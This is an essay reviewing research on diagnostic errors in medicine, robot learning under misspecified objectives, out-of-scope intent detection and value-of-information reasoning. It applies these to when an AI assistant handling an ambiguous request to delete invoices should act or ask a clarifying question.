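Residents in Mamede's later experiments slowed down when a case was likely to mislead them, but some still got it wrong. In one of these experiments, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020), 62 residents in Rotterdam first judged how plausible the suggested diagnoses were for several cases. This brought certain diseases to mind, such as inflammatory bowel disease. The residents then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled diseases they had just seen but had other causes, such as coeliac disease that looked like inflammatory bowel disease.

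Finally, the residents had two seconds to decide whether each of 24 findings belonged to a particular disease. The researchers split the residents into two equal groups by how many discriminating features they recognised, meaning findings that separate a disease from its look-alikes. Across the four misleading cases, the better-informed residents wrongly gave a recently seen diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 times for the others. The groups did not differ significantly on the other four cases. Both groups spent just over 79 seconds on each misleading case, about four seconds more than the average for the other cases, so thinking for longer does not explain why the better-informed residents made fewer of these errors.

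Dhaliwal describes a later experiment in which Mamede's team gave 68 residents cases with misleading findings like those in the students' cases. One patient was confused and had a family history of dementia, but the evidence pointed strongly to vitamin B12 deficiency. The residents who had recalled fewer discriminating features a week earlier chose the misleading diagnosis more often, although they took as much time as the others.

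In both experiments the residents already differed in knowledge, and those who knew more may also have differed in other ways. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) addressed this by teaching the knowledge in a randomised trial. They assigned 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals to practise for two hours on either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. The residents made a first diagnosis of each case, then listed the findings that supported it, the findings that contradicted it and the expected findings that were absent. They did the same for alternative diagnoses, picked out the features that belonged to only one disease, and then compared their notes with tables that experts had filled in.

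A week later, in what looked like an unrelated study, the residents read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. They then diagnosed six new cases, three of which resembled the disease they had just read about. On these three, residents who had practised on that group of diseases scored 0.40, while those who had practised on the other group scored 0.24. In cases where nothing had misled the residents, practice made no significant difference.

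This trial is the best evidence for the knowledge view because all the residents had practised the same way of questioning a diagnosis and differed only in the diseases they had practised on. A general habit of reflection therefore can't explain the result. But residents who had practised on jaundice were still open to error about diarrhoea, and even those who had practised on the relevant diseases scored only 0.40 on difficult written cases. The researchers doubt that one session would have a lasting effect.

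### How much missing knowledge can explain

Graber's study of 100 errors seems to contradict this view, since his team attributed only about 3% of the cases to knowledge deficits. In the Rotterdam paper, Mamede and colleagues reply that such a study can show what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning but not why. They discuss a doctor who diagnosed sepsis in a patient with a high white cell count. The count had been stable, and the patient had myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder of the bone marrow. Graber's team classified the error as giving too much weight to a finding. But a doctor who knew about the syndrome without knowing that it could look like this would have made the same mistake.

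*Diagnostic errors by medical students* similarly suggests that Graber's team may have mistaken some hidden gaps in knowledge for premature closure. The study had more detailed information about how students reasoned than Graber's team probably had about doctors, and it found faulty knowledge far more often. But students know less than specialists, so the comparison doesn't prove that Graber's team missed such gaps.

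Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation either. Mamede, Splinter and colleagues write in *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* that flawed reasoning occurs even when physicians know enough to solve the problem. Ely's doctors in Iowa knew about blood clots in the lungs. Norman and colleagues can still account for such cases because they refer to a lack of *access* to knowledge, which includes failing to recall facts a doctor has learned. This makes their view hard to refute, since almost any missed diagnosis would count as a knowledge problem.

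The two views still differ over the remedy. A general question such as "What else could it be?" may be enough for a doctor who has the knowledge and only needs a reminder, but a doctor who doesn't know which findings separate two diseases will get little from it and would benefit more from a specific fact. Trials that compare general and content checklists can test this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute comparably to diagnostic failure.

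Knowledge and closure probably also affect each other. A doctor who doesn't know what separates two diseases sees less reason to keep looking and learns less from looking again.

### Separating look-alike requests

This view implies that developers should teach an AI assistant what distinguishes similar intents, rather than make it hesitate more. In the invoice example, a user could write "Clear the March invoices out of the shared folder" whether they wanted the files deleted or moved to the auditors' folder. The remark about the index helps the assistant tell these intents apart only if it knows what the index is for.

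Suppose the assistant has thought of both possibilities and starts with odds of 5 to 1 for deletion. As before, 2% of users who want the invoices deleted as clutter would mention the index. If 40% of users who want them moved would mention it, the remark is 20 times as likely from someone who wants a move, and the odds become 4 to 1 for moving. An assistant that thinks the remark is equally likely from either user stays at 5 to 1 for deletion, and rereading the request doesn't change that.

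Requests can contain misleading findings too. The phrase "before the auditors arrive" may strongly suggest that someone is hiding records, although honest people also prepare for audits. Developers could test an assistant by placing the phrase at the beginning of some requests and at the end of others, without changing the meaning. If the assistant infers concealment mainly when the phrase comes first, the problem is how it processes evidence, as with the residents whose accuracy depended on the order. If it infers concealment too often, and equally often in both versions, it probably overestimates how often the phrase signals concealment, and better information about what people write before audits should help.

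Developers could adapt the Brazilian exercise to supply this kind of knowledge. They could collect requests with almost the same wording but different aims, and mark the details that distinguish them. They could also note what a user with each aim would mention, so that the assistant can recognise when something is missing. The comparison has to include the right look-alikes, because practice at telling clutter from concealment would not teach the assistant to recognise a request to move files.

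No one has shown that this would work as well for requests as it did for diseases. Even in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether AI support helps clinicians most by sharpening the distinction between competing hypotheses. Dhaliwal suspected in 2024 that computers would do very well on cases like Mamede's, where the relevant knowledge is in textbooks, but the purpose of one company's index is not in a textbook. The company can supply some of these local facts in advance, such as where auditors collect their files and how long it must keep its invoices. Other facts, such as why this user wants the folder cleared today, may be known only to the user, so the assistant has to ask.

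## The view that the right answer was never on the list

A doctor can take a time-out and know exactly which findings separate two diseases, yet still choose only among the diseases under consideration, which may not include the right one. Some psychologists and robotics researchers have studied this problem directly. They hold that a reasoner that treats an incomplete list as complete can weigh every candidate correctly and still become confident in the best of several wrong answers.

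### Why a ranking cannot reject the whole list

To apply Bayes's theorem, the reasoner multiplies each candidate's prior (its probability before the evidence) by its likelihood (the probability of seeing that evidence if the candidate is true). The reasoner then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100%. This division, called normalisation, assumes that one of the candidates is right.

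In the invoice example, the assistant considers whether the user wants to delete the invoices as clutter (reading A) or hide them from the auditors (reading B). Suppose, with invented figures, that a user who wanted A would make a request with all these details 2 times in 1,000, a likelihood of 0.002. For a user who wanted B, the likelihood is 0.0005. If both readings start with the same prior, then:

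probability of A = (0.5 × 0.002) / (0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.0005) = 80%

Likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.05 would also give A a probability of 80%. In that case, one in five users who wanted A would make such a request, so A would be a decent explanation. With the smaller figures, A explains the request badly and B explains it even worse. Both cases give 80% because normalisation keeps only the ratio between the readings. The 80% is the probability of A assuming the user wants either A or B.

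The assistant can't solve this by rejecting every reading with a low likelihood. Any detailed request is improbable, even under the right reading, because people can phrase the same request in many ways and include or omit many details. A likelihood of 0.002 counts against A only if some other explanation would make the request much more probable.

### Adding "other" to the list

A residual category makes that comparison possible. It is an explicit "none of the above" entry that receives its own probability. Suppose the assistant gives "other" a prior of 0.05 and divides the remaining 0.95 equally between A and B. The result depends on how likely the request would be if the user wanted something else:

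| Reading | No residual category | "Other" has likelihood 0.05 | "Other" has likelihood 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete clutter | 80% | 26% | 66% |
| B: hide records | 20% | 6% | 17% |
| Other | – | 68% | 17% |

If the likelihood under "Other" is 0.05, the assistant should conclude that it has probably misunderstood the request, but if it is 0.005, the assistant should still favour A. "Other" overtakes A when its likelihood passes 0.019, and the assistant cannot determine from the request whether the correct value is above or below that.

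Nobody knows what likelihood to give an unspecified explanation. To estimate the likelihood under A, the assistant can imagine what someone who wants to tidy up would write. "Other" doesn't describe any particular person. It covers users who want the invoices moved, archived, printed or renamed, and users with aims nobody has thought of. Its likelihood is an average over all these aims, weighted by how common each one is.

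For example, suppose the likelihood of such a request is 0.2 for users who want the invoices moved to the auditors' folder and almost zero for users with any other unlisted aim. If a quarter of the users with unlisted aims want the invoices moved there, the likelihood of "other" is 0.05. If only one in 40 does, it is 0.005. To choose between these figures, the assistant would need to know how common this aim is among the aims it hasn't considered.

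Even a rough residual category can improve the decision. If the assistant rules out B and the list has no "other" entry, the probability of A is 100%, so the assistant has no reason to ask anything. Adding the entry lowers that probability to 28% or 79%, depending on the likelihood of "other". Either figure leaves enough doubt to justify a short question before an assistant deletes financial records.

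### How doctors judge "none of the above"

People have trouble with residual categories too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 doctors in training at Stanford about a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen. Her last period had been four weeks earlier. Half the doctors, chosen at random, divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

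The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities 69%, counting the three added diseases together with what was left of "none of the above". The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. Since both groups read the same case, the two sets of answers can't both be right. The doctors' confidence in gastroenteritis depended on whether the list named the alternatives, though the experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

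Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who both took part in this research, had developed support theory to explain such results. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and a more detailed description generally seems more probable. "Death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" therefore tends to receive a higher probability than "death due to an accident", although both cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler call adding such detail "unpacking". It can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and draw attention to ones they already had in mind.

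A further experiment separated attention from memory. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to judge the probability of just one of four outcomes. The averages were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living between one and ten years
- 69% for living longer than ten years

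Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. The physicians almost certainly knew that patients may live for shorter or longer periods. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was judging because nobody had spelled out the others.

The team also tested whether people simply overrate whatever a researcher asks about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay, and their average was 78%. The other half estimated the probability that he would die, and their average was 21%. The two averages add up to 99%, so the excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities and naming one made the other obvious.

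Unpacking also affected what students recommended. Another 148 students read about a woman with lupus, an immune disease, who was taking steroids and had a fever and a headache. When the case mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a CT scan of her head. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull, 32% did.

The researchers advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. Following this advice, the invoice assistant would list some things that "other" might contain before giving it a probability. The list might well include moving the files, which would solve the problem. But unpacking can only produce explanations that are already in the hypothesis space. The doctors at Stanford had surely all heard of appendicitis, so it was in theirs and a reminder was enough.

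### A robot that doubts all its explanations

Robots face this harder problem when their designers leave out something that people care about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. Suppose a woman wants the arm farther from her body, and her push happens to bring it closer to the table as well. If the robot's possible objectives include distance from the table but not distance from people, it learns to carry the cup lower. Giving each objective a probability doesn't prevent this mistake, because the robot still assumes that one of them is correct.

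The team's solution builds on earlier work on predicting how pedestrians move, in which a robot trusts its predictions less when people behave in ways it didn't expect. It relies on the Boltzmann model of human choice, which assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes. Each objective assigns a cost to every path the arm could take, and a person with that objective is more likely to choose a path with a lower cost:

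probability of a path = exp(−β × its cost) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible paths

The parameter β (beta) describes how closely the person's behaviour follows the objective. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, the person chooses the best path almost every time.

Suppose the person can show the robot four paths, with invented penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3 if the person wants the cup close to the table. With β at 0, each path has a probability of 25%. With β at 1, the probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If the person shows the path with penalty 0, a β of 1 explains the choice better than a β of 0, by 64% to 25%. If the person shows the path with penalty 2, a β of 0 explains it better, by 25% to 9%, so the robot would treat random behaviour as a better explanation than an attempt to stay close to the table.

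Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead assigns a probability to every combination of an objective and a value of β, and updates these probabilities with Bayes's theorem whenever a person demonstrates something. If one objective explains the demonstration well, the combination of that objective and a high β becomes more probable. If the most probable β is low under every objective, the person looks erratic whichever objective the robot assumes. People demonstrating a simple task are rarely that erratic, so this suggests that the true objective is missing from the robot's list. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on as before.

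A β of 0 works much like a residual category with a known likelihood. The robot compares each listed objective with the assumption that every path is equally likely, so it doesn't have to predict what a person with an unknown objective would do. This assumption is a crude stand-in for "something else", since people with an unlisted objective don't act at random, but it gives the robot a fixed standard that the listed objectives have to beat.

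### What the robot noticed and what it missed

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three things a person might want: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It allowed 19 ways of weighting them.

When participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct objective. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their bodies, an objective that was not in the robot's set, it assigned a low β to every objective in the set, as the researchers had hoped.

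Two other tests went less well. In one, the participants again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. In the other, the participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, an objective the robot did know. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise. The robot identified the objective only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

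Pushes call for a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about, such as the height of the cup. It then finds the gentlest push that would have had the same effect and compares the two:

estimated β = constant / (squared force of the actual push − squared force of the gentlest push)

Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down with little more force than necessary, so the estimated β is high. If someone pushes hard to the side and lowers the cup only by accident, most of the force did nothing to lower it. The estimated β is then low, and the robot learns little or nothing from the push.

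Twelve people tried this version in four tasks. When they corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, such as the cup's angle in one task, the robot's behaviour ended up significantly closer to what they wanted than with a fixed β. When the model included the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with this version. The robot avoided learning something wrong about the table, but it never learned to hold the cup upright.

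The same comparison works for the invoices. A user who wanted them deleted could have stopped after "Clear the March invoices out of the shared folder". Reading A doesn't explain why the user made the extra effort to mention the index, just as wanting the cup lower doesn't explain a hard sideways push on the robot arm. But adding words takes little effort, and people often add unnecessary ones, so the remark is probably weaker evidence than the push.

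This version also has the problem of an unknown likelihood. Deciding whether a push makes sense requires the values of β that are typical of pushes the robot can explain and pushes it can't. Bobu and colleagues estimated both patterns from the pushes of another 12 people whose intentions they knew. They also had to choose how widely the effects of an unexplained push would vary, a setting they could not yet calibrate automatically. If it is much too high or too low, the robot treats every push as explained and never detects misspecification.

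### When a rich list can explain anything

Bobu and colleagues consider another limitation more fundamental. A robot with many possible objectives can usually find one that fits the person's behaviour fairly well, and it then treats the remaining mismatch as minor noise. The confusion between the person's body and the laptop happened with only three features. A language model can generate far more possible aims, so it will nearly always find a tolerable reading of a single request.

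This problem grows quickly with the number of wrong objectives. In a simplified calculation where each wrong objective has a 5% chance of fitting a given demonstration by accident, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fits is 62% with 19 wrong objectives and practically 100% with 1,000. The researchers propose collecting more input, and more varied input, because a wrong objective that explains one demonstration will probably fail on another. If the same objective has to fit three independent demonstrations, the chance of an accidental match falls to about 0.2% with 19 wrong objectives and 12% with 1,000.

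An assistant usually has to act on a single request. It can look for more evidence in the index or the user's earlier requests, or ask the user a question, and it should prefer evidence that would be surprising if its favoured reading were right. If it finds a recent message in which the user told the auditors where to look for the March invoices, deletion no longer fits, even if the assistant easily explained away the remark about the index.

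A low β doesn't always mean that an objective is missing, either. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a poor model of how people act. The participants who gradually lowered the cup had an objective on the robot's list, but they didn't pursue it the way the robot's model predicted. Similarly, a user may want exactly what the assistant thinks they want but phrase the request strangely. Asking the user would settle either case.

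### Robots that ask about neglected preferences

Bobu's group has since taught robots to ask about the source of their uncertainty. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the single β with a separate one for each feature, because a person who demonstrates a task may attend to only some features. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person either doesn't care about the laptop or forgot about it. The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

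In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved what the robot had learned, but only by about 2% of the range between the worst and best possible results. When the robot asked for more demonstrations without naming the feature, it performed slightly worse on average.

Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) makes the user's part easier. The robot shows the person two paths that differ mainly in the neglected feature and asks which is better. After five such questions in simulations, the robot performed 13% better on average than one that chose its questions by a standard method. In a study with 12 people, naming the feature before each question improved the result further, although some participants disliked having to focus on a single feature.

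Both methods start with a set of features that might matter. A robot using them can discover that a person neglected the laptop, but it can't ask about distance from the body unless someone has put that feature in the set. The newer robots therefore ask better questions about a narrower problem, and the low β from the earlier work is still the warning sign of a missing feature.

Language models don't always ask about goals they haven't been told. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), researchers gave models from four families a person's plan and only some of that person's goals, and none of the models asked about the rest. However, the prompts told them to name all the goals in one attempt, which may have discouraged questions.

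### Requests outside a system's scope

Developers of customer service systems have worked on a practical version of the same problem. These systems assign each message to one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or setting an alarm, and each intent triggers an action. A message that fits none of the intents is out of scope, and if the system fails to reject it, the customer gets the wrong action. CLINC150, a widely used test set, contains messages for 150 intents and out-of-scope messages.

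A system's confidence in its best match can be useless for spotting messages that fit none of its intents. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that matches CLINC150 messages to intents, and reports a test of whether its confidence was higher for messages that belonged to one of the intents. The score was 0.513, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The network wasn't designed to reject messages, but the result shows that a system built to find the best match doesn't automatically learn to recognize when no intent fits.

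Developers can add a residual category by describing an "out of scope" label in a language model's instructions. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses this approach, though language models don't always choose "none of the above" when they should. Another approach is to decide whether a message belongs to any intent before comparing the intents with one another.

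Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, take the second approach. A small language model converts each training message into 384 numbers, which can be treated as a position in space, so that messages with similar meanings lie close together. People phrase the same intent in different ways, so the method divides the messages for each intent into two clusters. It then draws a boundary around the centre of each cluster:

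radius = average distance of the cluster's messages from the centre + λ × standard deviation of those distances

When a new message arrives, a component called the gate measures its distance from each cluster's centre and divides that distance by the cluster's radius. If the smallest result is 1 or less, the message lies inside at least one boundary and goes on to other models that choose the intent. Otherwise, the gate rejects it.

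Suppose the messages in the nearest cluster lie 10 units from its centre on average, with a standard deviation of 2. With λ at 0.5, the radius is 11. A new message at a distance of 11.5 scores 1.05, so the gate rejects it, even if every other centre is 50 units away. Normalisation would have made this intent look nearly certain because the others are so much farther away. The gate avoids that mistake because it compares the message with known examples of the intent rather than with competing intents.

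The researchers tested the gate by treating some intents in each dataset as unknown. With half of the CLINC150 intents known, the method scored 92 out of 100 for detecting out-of-scope messages, compared with 90 for the best competing method. The score combines how many out-of-scope messages a system catches with how many of its rejections are correct. When the researchers removed the gate and left rejection to the model that sorts messages into broad topics, the score fell to 70.

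The system scored lower than most of the others tested at identifying known intents, with 80 against 86 for the best of them. When three-quarters of the intents were known, the gap widened to 66 against 89. Xu and colleagues blame the models that choose the intent and suggest replacing them. But the score would also fall if the gate wrongly rejected known requests, so better models behind the gate may not close the whole gap.

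Rejected messages can help developers extend the list. *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* (2026) describes a common two-stage procedure in which a system first separates the unknown messages and then groups them into new categories. If many employees ask to have files moved before an audit, the developers can add that intent. When the first employee asks, however, the system still has to detect that the request matches no intent on the list.

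### Why a good threshold may not travel

To choose λ, developers again have to decide how well an unknown explanation should fit. With λ at 1 instead of 0.5, the radius in the example is 12, the message scores 0.96 and the gate accepts it. Xu and colleagues chose λ using messages they treated as out of scope, and settled on 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for their other two datasets. Developers who do the same learn to reject messages like the ones in their sample, but users may send quite different ones.

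*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) measures how badly such a setting can fail on a new task. The researchers tested models that choose from a list of options supplied with each text. For each text they prepared one list that included the right answer and one that didn't, and both lists also offered "none". A model would reject the whole list if the probability it gave to "none" was above a threshold. The researchers used 80 pairs of lists from one task to choose the threshold that rejected the most lists without the right answer while rejecting at most 5% of the lists with it.

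For a model named Jev, the best threshold for classifying encyclopedia entries was 6%. When the researchers applied it to a task about the emotions expressed in short texts, Jev detected 92% of the missing answers but also rejected 69% of the lists that contained the right answer. The threshold they derived from the emotion task was 100%, which no probability can exceed, so Jev never rejected a list on any task when they used it. Resetting the threshold with examples from the new task could fix the problem. With a threshold based on 80 pairs from a task about news topics, Jev detected 83% of the missing answers on that task and wrongly rejected 3% of the lists that contained the right answer.

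Changing the length of the list can also change how often a model rejects it, rightly or wrongly. The researchers gave a model named Laya the two CLINC150 intents that best matched each message, and then the ten best. The longer list contained the right intent for 98% of in-scope messages, up from 90%. Laya also recognised 99% of out-of-scope messages, up from 83%, but it rejected 49% of the lists that did contain the right intent, up from 15%. Jev, by contrast, recognised fewer out-of-scope messages with the longer list, 75% instead of 84%. Developers who lengthen an assistant's list of readings therefore need to retest its "other" category.

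*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports that out-of-scope texts are much harder to detect when they share the style of in-scope texts and differ only in finer points of meaning. "Clear the March invoices out of the shared folder" is similarly close to an ordinary request to delete files, and a gate that places the whole message at a single point would probably put it inside that boundary. The remark about the index is a small part of the message and might hardly move the point, so the assistant would still have to check the request phrase by phrase to catch it.

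## The view that committing early is often the right choice

Going through a request phrase by phrase and taking a diagnostic time-out both take time, and often neither changes the decision. Decision theorists, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, consider an early commitment an error only if the expected benefit of further inquiry justified the time, effort or money it would take. A doctor who skips an expensive test that would hardly ever change the treatment has decided well, even in the rare case where the test would have revealed another disease.

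This view defines "premature closure" more exactly, because how much checking is enough depends on how burdensome the next check would be and what harm it could prevent. A quick diagnosis can also spare a patient a needless test, a benefit that studies of known errors, such as Graber's, leave out.

### When to treat without another test

In the 1970s, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain the calculation. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment then brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. These are equal when p is at the treatment threshold:

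treatment threshold = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If the benefit of treatment is four times the harm, the threshold for treating is 20%, so the doctor should sometimes treat a disease that the patient probably doesn't have. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. Malaria can kill and needs quick action, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very likely. They want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

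The formula applies when the doctor has no more tests to run. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of testing, which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change what the doctor does.

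*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the range of probabilities in which a doctor should test depends on the treatment threshold and the accuracy of the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that the treatment threshold is 20% and that a harmless test gives the right result for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. A positive result then multiplies the odds of disease by 9, and a negative result divides them by 9. A positive result would raise a probability of about 3% to 20%, and a negative result would lower a probability of 69% to 20%, so the doctor should test between 3% and 69%. At 75%, even a negative result would leave the probability at 25%, so the doctor should start treatment without testing. The range is narrower if the test is risky or slow.

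A doctor who has started treatment should repeat the calculation when new evidence changes the probability, as the scans did for Newman-Toker's patient. The threshold for treatment can also change. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill.

Djulbegovic and colleagues write that few doctors use the model in practice, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors follow. The figures for benefit and harm come from trials on groups, and nobody knows them for an individual patient. Patients also differ in how much they mind side effects. If the patient in the example above considered them twice as bad, the treatment threshold would rise from 20% to 33%.

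### What a question is worth

The value of information is the amount by which an answer can be expected to improve a decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and applies it to AI agents that interrupt their users:

value of information = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

An answer never has negative value to a reasoner that uses answers correctly, because the reasoner can ignore it if it doesn't help. The only good reason not to ask is therefore the burden of asking.

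The calculation is simplest when a question would certainly reveal what the user wants. An assistant that asks pays for the question and then makes no error. An assistant that acts loses nothing if its favoured reading is right, and otherwise pays the full cost of the error. It should therefore ask when:

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of asking

Suppose an assistant is 80% confident that the user wants the March invoices deleted as clutter, and asking would take two minutes of the user's time. If a wrong deletion would take the user 60 minutes to put right, deleting without asking would lose the user 12 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the user could restore the files in 5 minutes, the average loss would be only 1 minute, so the assistant should delete them without asking. It will be wrong one time in five, but the user will lose less time overall than if it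 always asked.

This result depends on the 80% being right. In an earlier example, adding a residual category lowered the assistant's confidence in A to 26%. At 26%, acting loses 3.7 minutes on average even when an error wastes only 5 minutes, so the assistant should ask. With the other likelihood in that example, confidence fell only to 66%. The average loss is then 1.7 minutes, and the assistant should still act.

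Someone who favours routine checks could object that the rule is least useful to an overconfident reasoner. An assistant that is wrongly 99% confident expects to lose 0.6 minutes in the high-stakes case, so it deletes the files. A decision theorist can reply that the assistant needs better calibration and that asking about everything would be a poor substitute. But the assistant has to discover that its confidence is wrong, and the rule gives it no way to do that.

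Developers can also make errors less harmful. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) recommends that software unsure of a user's goal do less, but do it correctly. The assistant could move the invoices to a folder the user can restore them from, which might cut the time lost to an error from 60 minutes to 5.

People seem to follow a rough version of the asking rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. When the customer's taste was unclear, participants tended to list every drink if there were few and ask a question if there were many. In another experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to act or ask after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" They were more inclined to ask when a mistake would have worse consequences,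 such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

The effect of cost was small, though, at about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Having two possible actions instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points. Adding a third did not raise it further, although it makes a wrong guess more likely. Participants responded mostly to whether there was any doubt at all.

### Letting a language model do the calculation

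*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to estimate the quantities in this calculation. The model assigns a probability to each possible intent, simulates possible answers to a question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each one. It asks the question if the average improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking.

The researchers compared this method with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or stopping at a fixed level of confidence. One test combined guessing animals, worth 1 point each, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10. The best simpler rule changed with the penalty for each question, which fits the theory. In the invoice example, the assistant needs 97% confidence to act when an error wastes 60 minutes but only 60% when it wastes 5. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the value-of-information method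 scored 5.01 and the best simpler rule scored 3.65.

With a penalty of 0.20 per question, however, the method scored −0.96, while a model that never asked scored 0. The questions weren't worth asking at that penalty, so the model had probably overestimated their value. Its probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

### Closed and open questions

Dong and colleagues restricted the models to closed questions, which offer a fixed choice of answers, because having only a few possible replies makes the calculation manageable. Closed questions are also quick to answer. But suppose the assistant asks, "Are you clearing out clutter or keeping these from the auditors?" when the user wants the invoices moved to the auditors' own folder. The user can't say "neither" if the only options are two buttons, and even a user who can type a reply may be in a hurry and pick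 whichever option seems closer. If the user picks clutter, the question has made the assistant almost certain of a wrong reading.

An open question, such as "What should happen to the invoices?", lets the user supply a reading that the assistant has not thought of. It costs more, because the user has to compose a reply and the assistant has to interpret it. Suppose a closed question takes half a minute and an open one takes two minutes, and that any user who wants neither option ends up choosing a wrong one. The open question is then worth the extra time when:

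probability that neither option is right × cost of an error > 1.5 minutes

This holds once the probability exceeds 2.5% if an error wastes 60 minutes, or 30% if it wastes 5 minutes.

A closed question that also allows another answer, such as "Should I delete these, or did you have something else in mind?", takes little more effort than one that doesn't. The doctors in Redelmeier's study underrated possibilities that their list didn't name, and users might similarly overlook "something else". The risk is probably smaller for users because they generally know what they want.

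### A method that chooses between asking and acting

A language model can also write out imagined replies in full, which makes it possible to estimate the value of an open question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, take this approach in a system called REVOIR. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could refer to the 1947 film or one of several remakes. REVOIR proceeds as follows:

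1. A language model proposes five readings of the question, each of which calls for a different answer.
2. The model scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The system divides the scores by their total, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
3. The model drafts an answer and estimates how well it would serve a user with each reading. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
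4. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it plays a user with each reading in turn, writes that user's reply, revises the weights and drafts a new answer. The average quality of the new answers is the value of the question.
5. The system subtracts a cost for long questions and replies. If the best question is still worth more than answering now, it asks that question.

After a real reply, the model can drop readings and propose new ones before the system decides again.

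The researchers compared REVOIR with two methods based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the readings. One keeps asking questions until the entropy falls below a set level. The other, REIGN, looks for the question that reduces entropy most after subtracting the same penalties as REVOIR. Both can waste the user's time, because a question can reduce entropy without affecting the decision. For example, an assistant could ask whether the invoices are clutter or the drive is full. The answer would separate two readings, but the assistant would delete the files either way.

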